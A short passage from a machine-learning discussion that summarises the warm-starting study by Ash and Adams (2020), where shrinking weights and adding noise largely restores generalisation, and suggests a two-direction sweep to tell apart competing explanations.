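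Ash and Adams (2020) found a similar effect in *On Warm-Starting Neural Network Training*. Networks that trained on half of the data before seeing all of it fitted the training examples as well as networks that started with the full set, but did worse on new ones. Shrinking the weights and adding noise before the second phase largely closed the gap. That resembles freeing a ball from a poor valley, but very slow learning after the first phase could produce the same results. A slow sweep in both directions would help distinguish these explanations.
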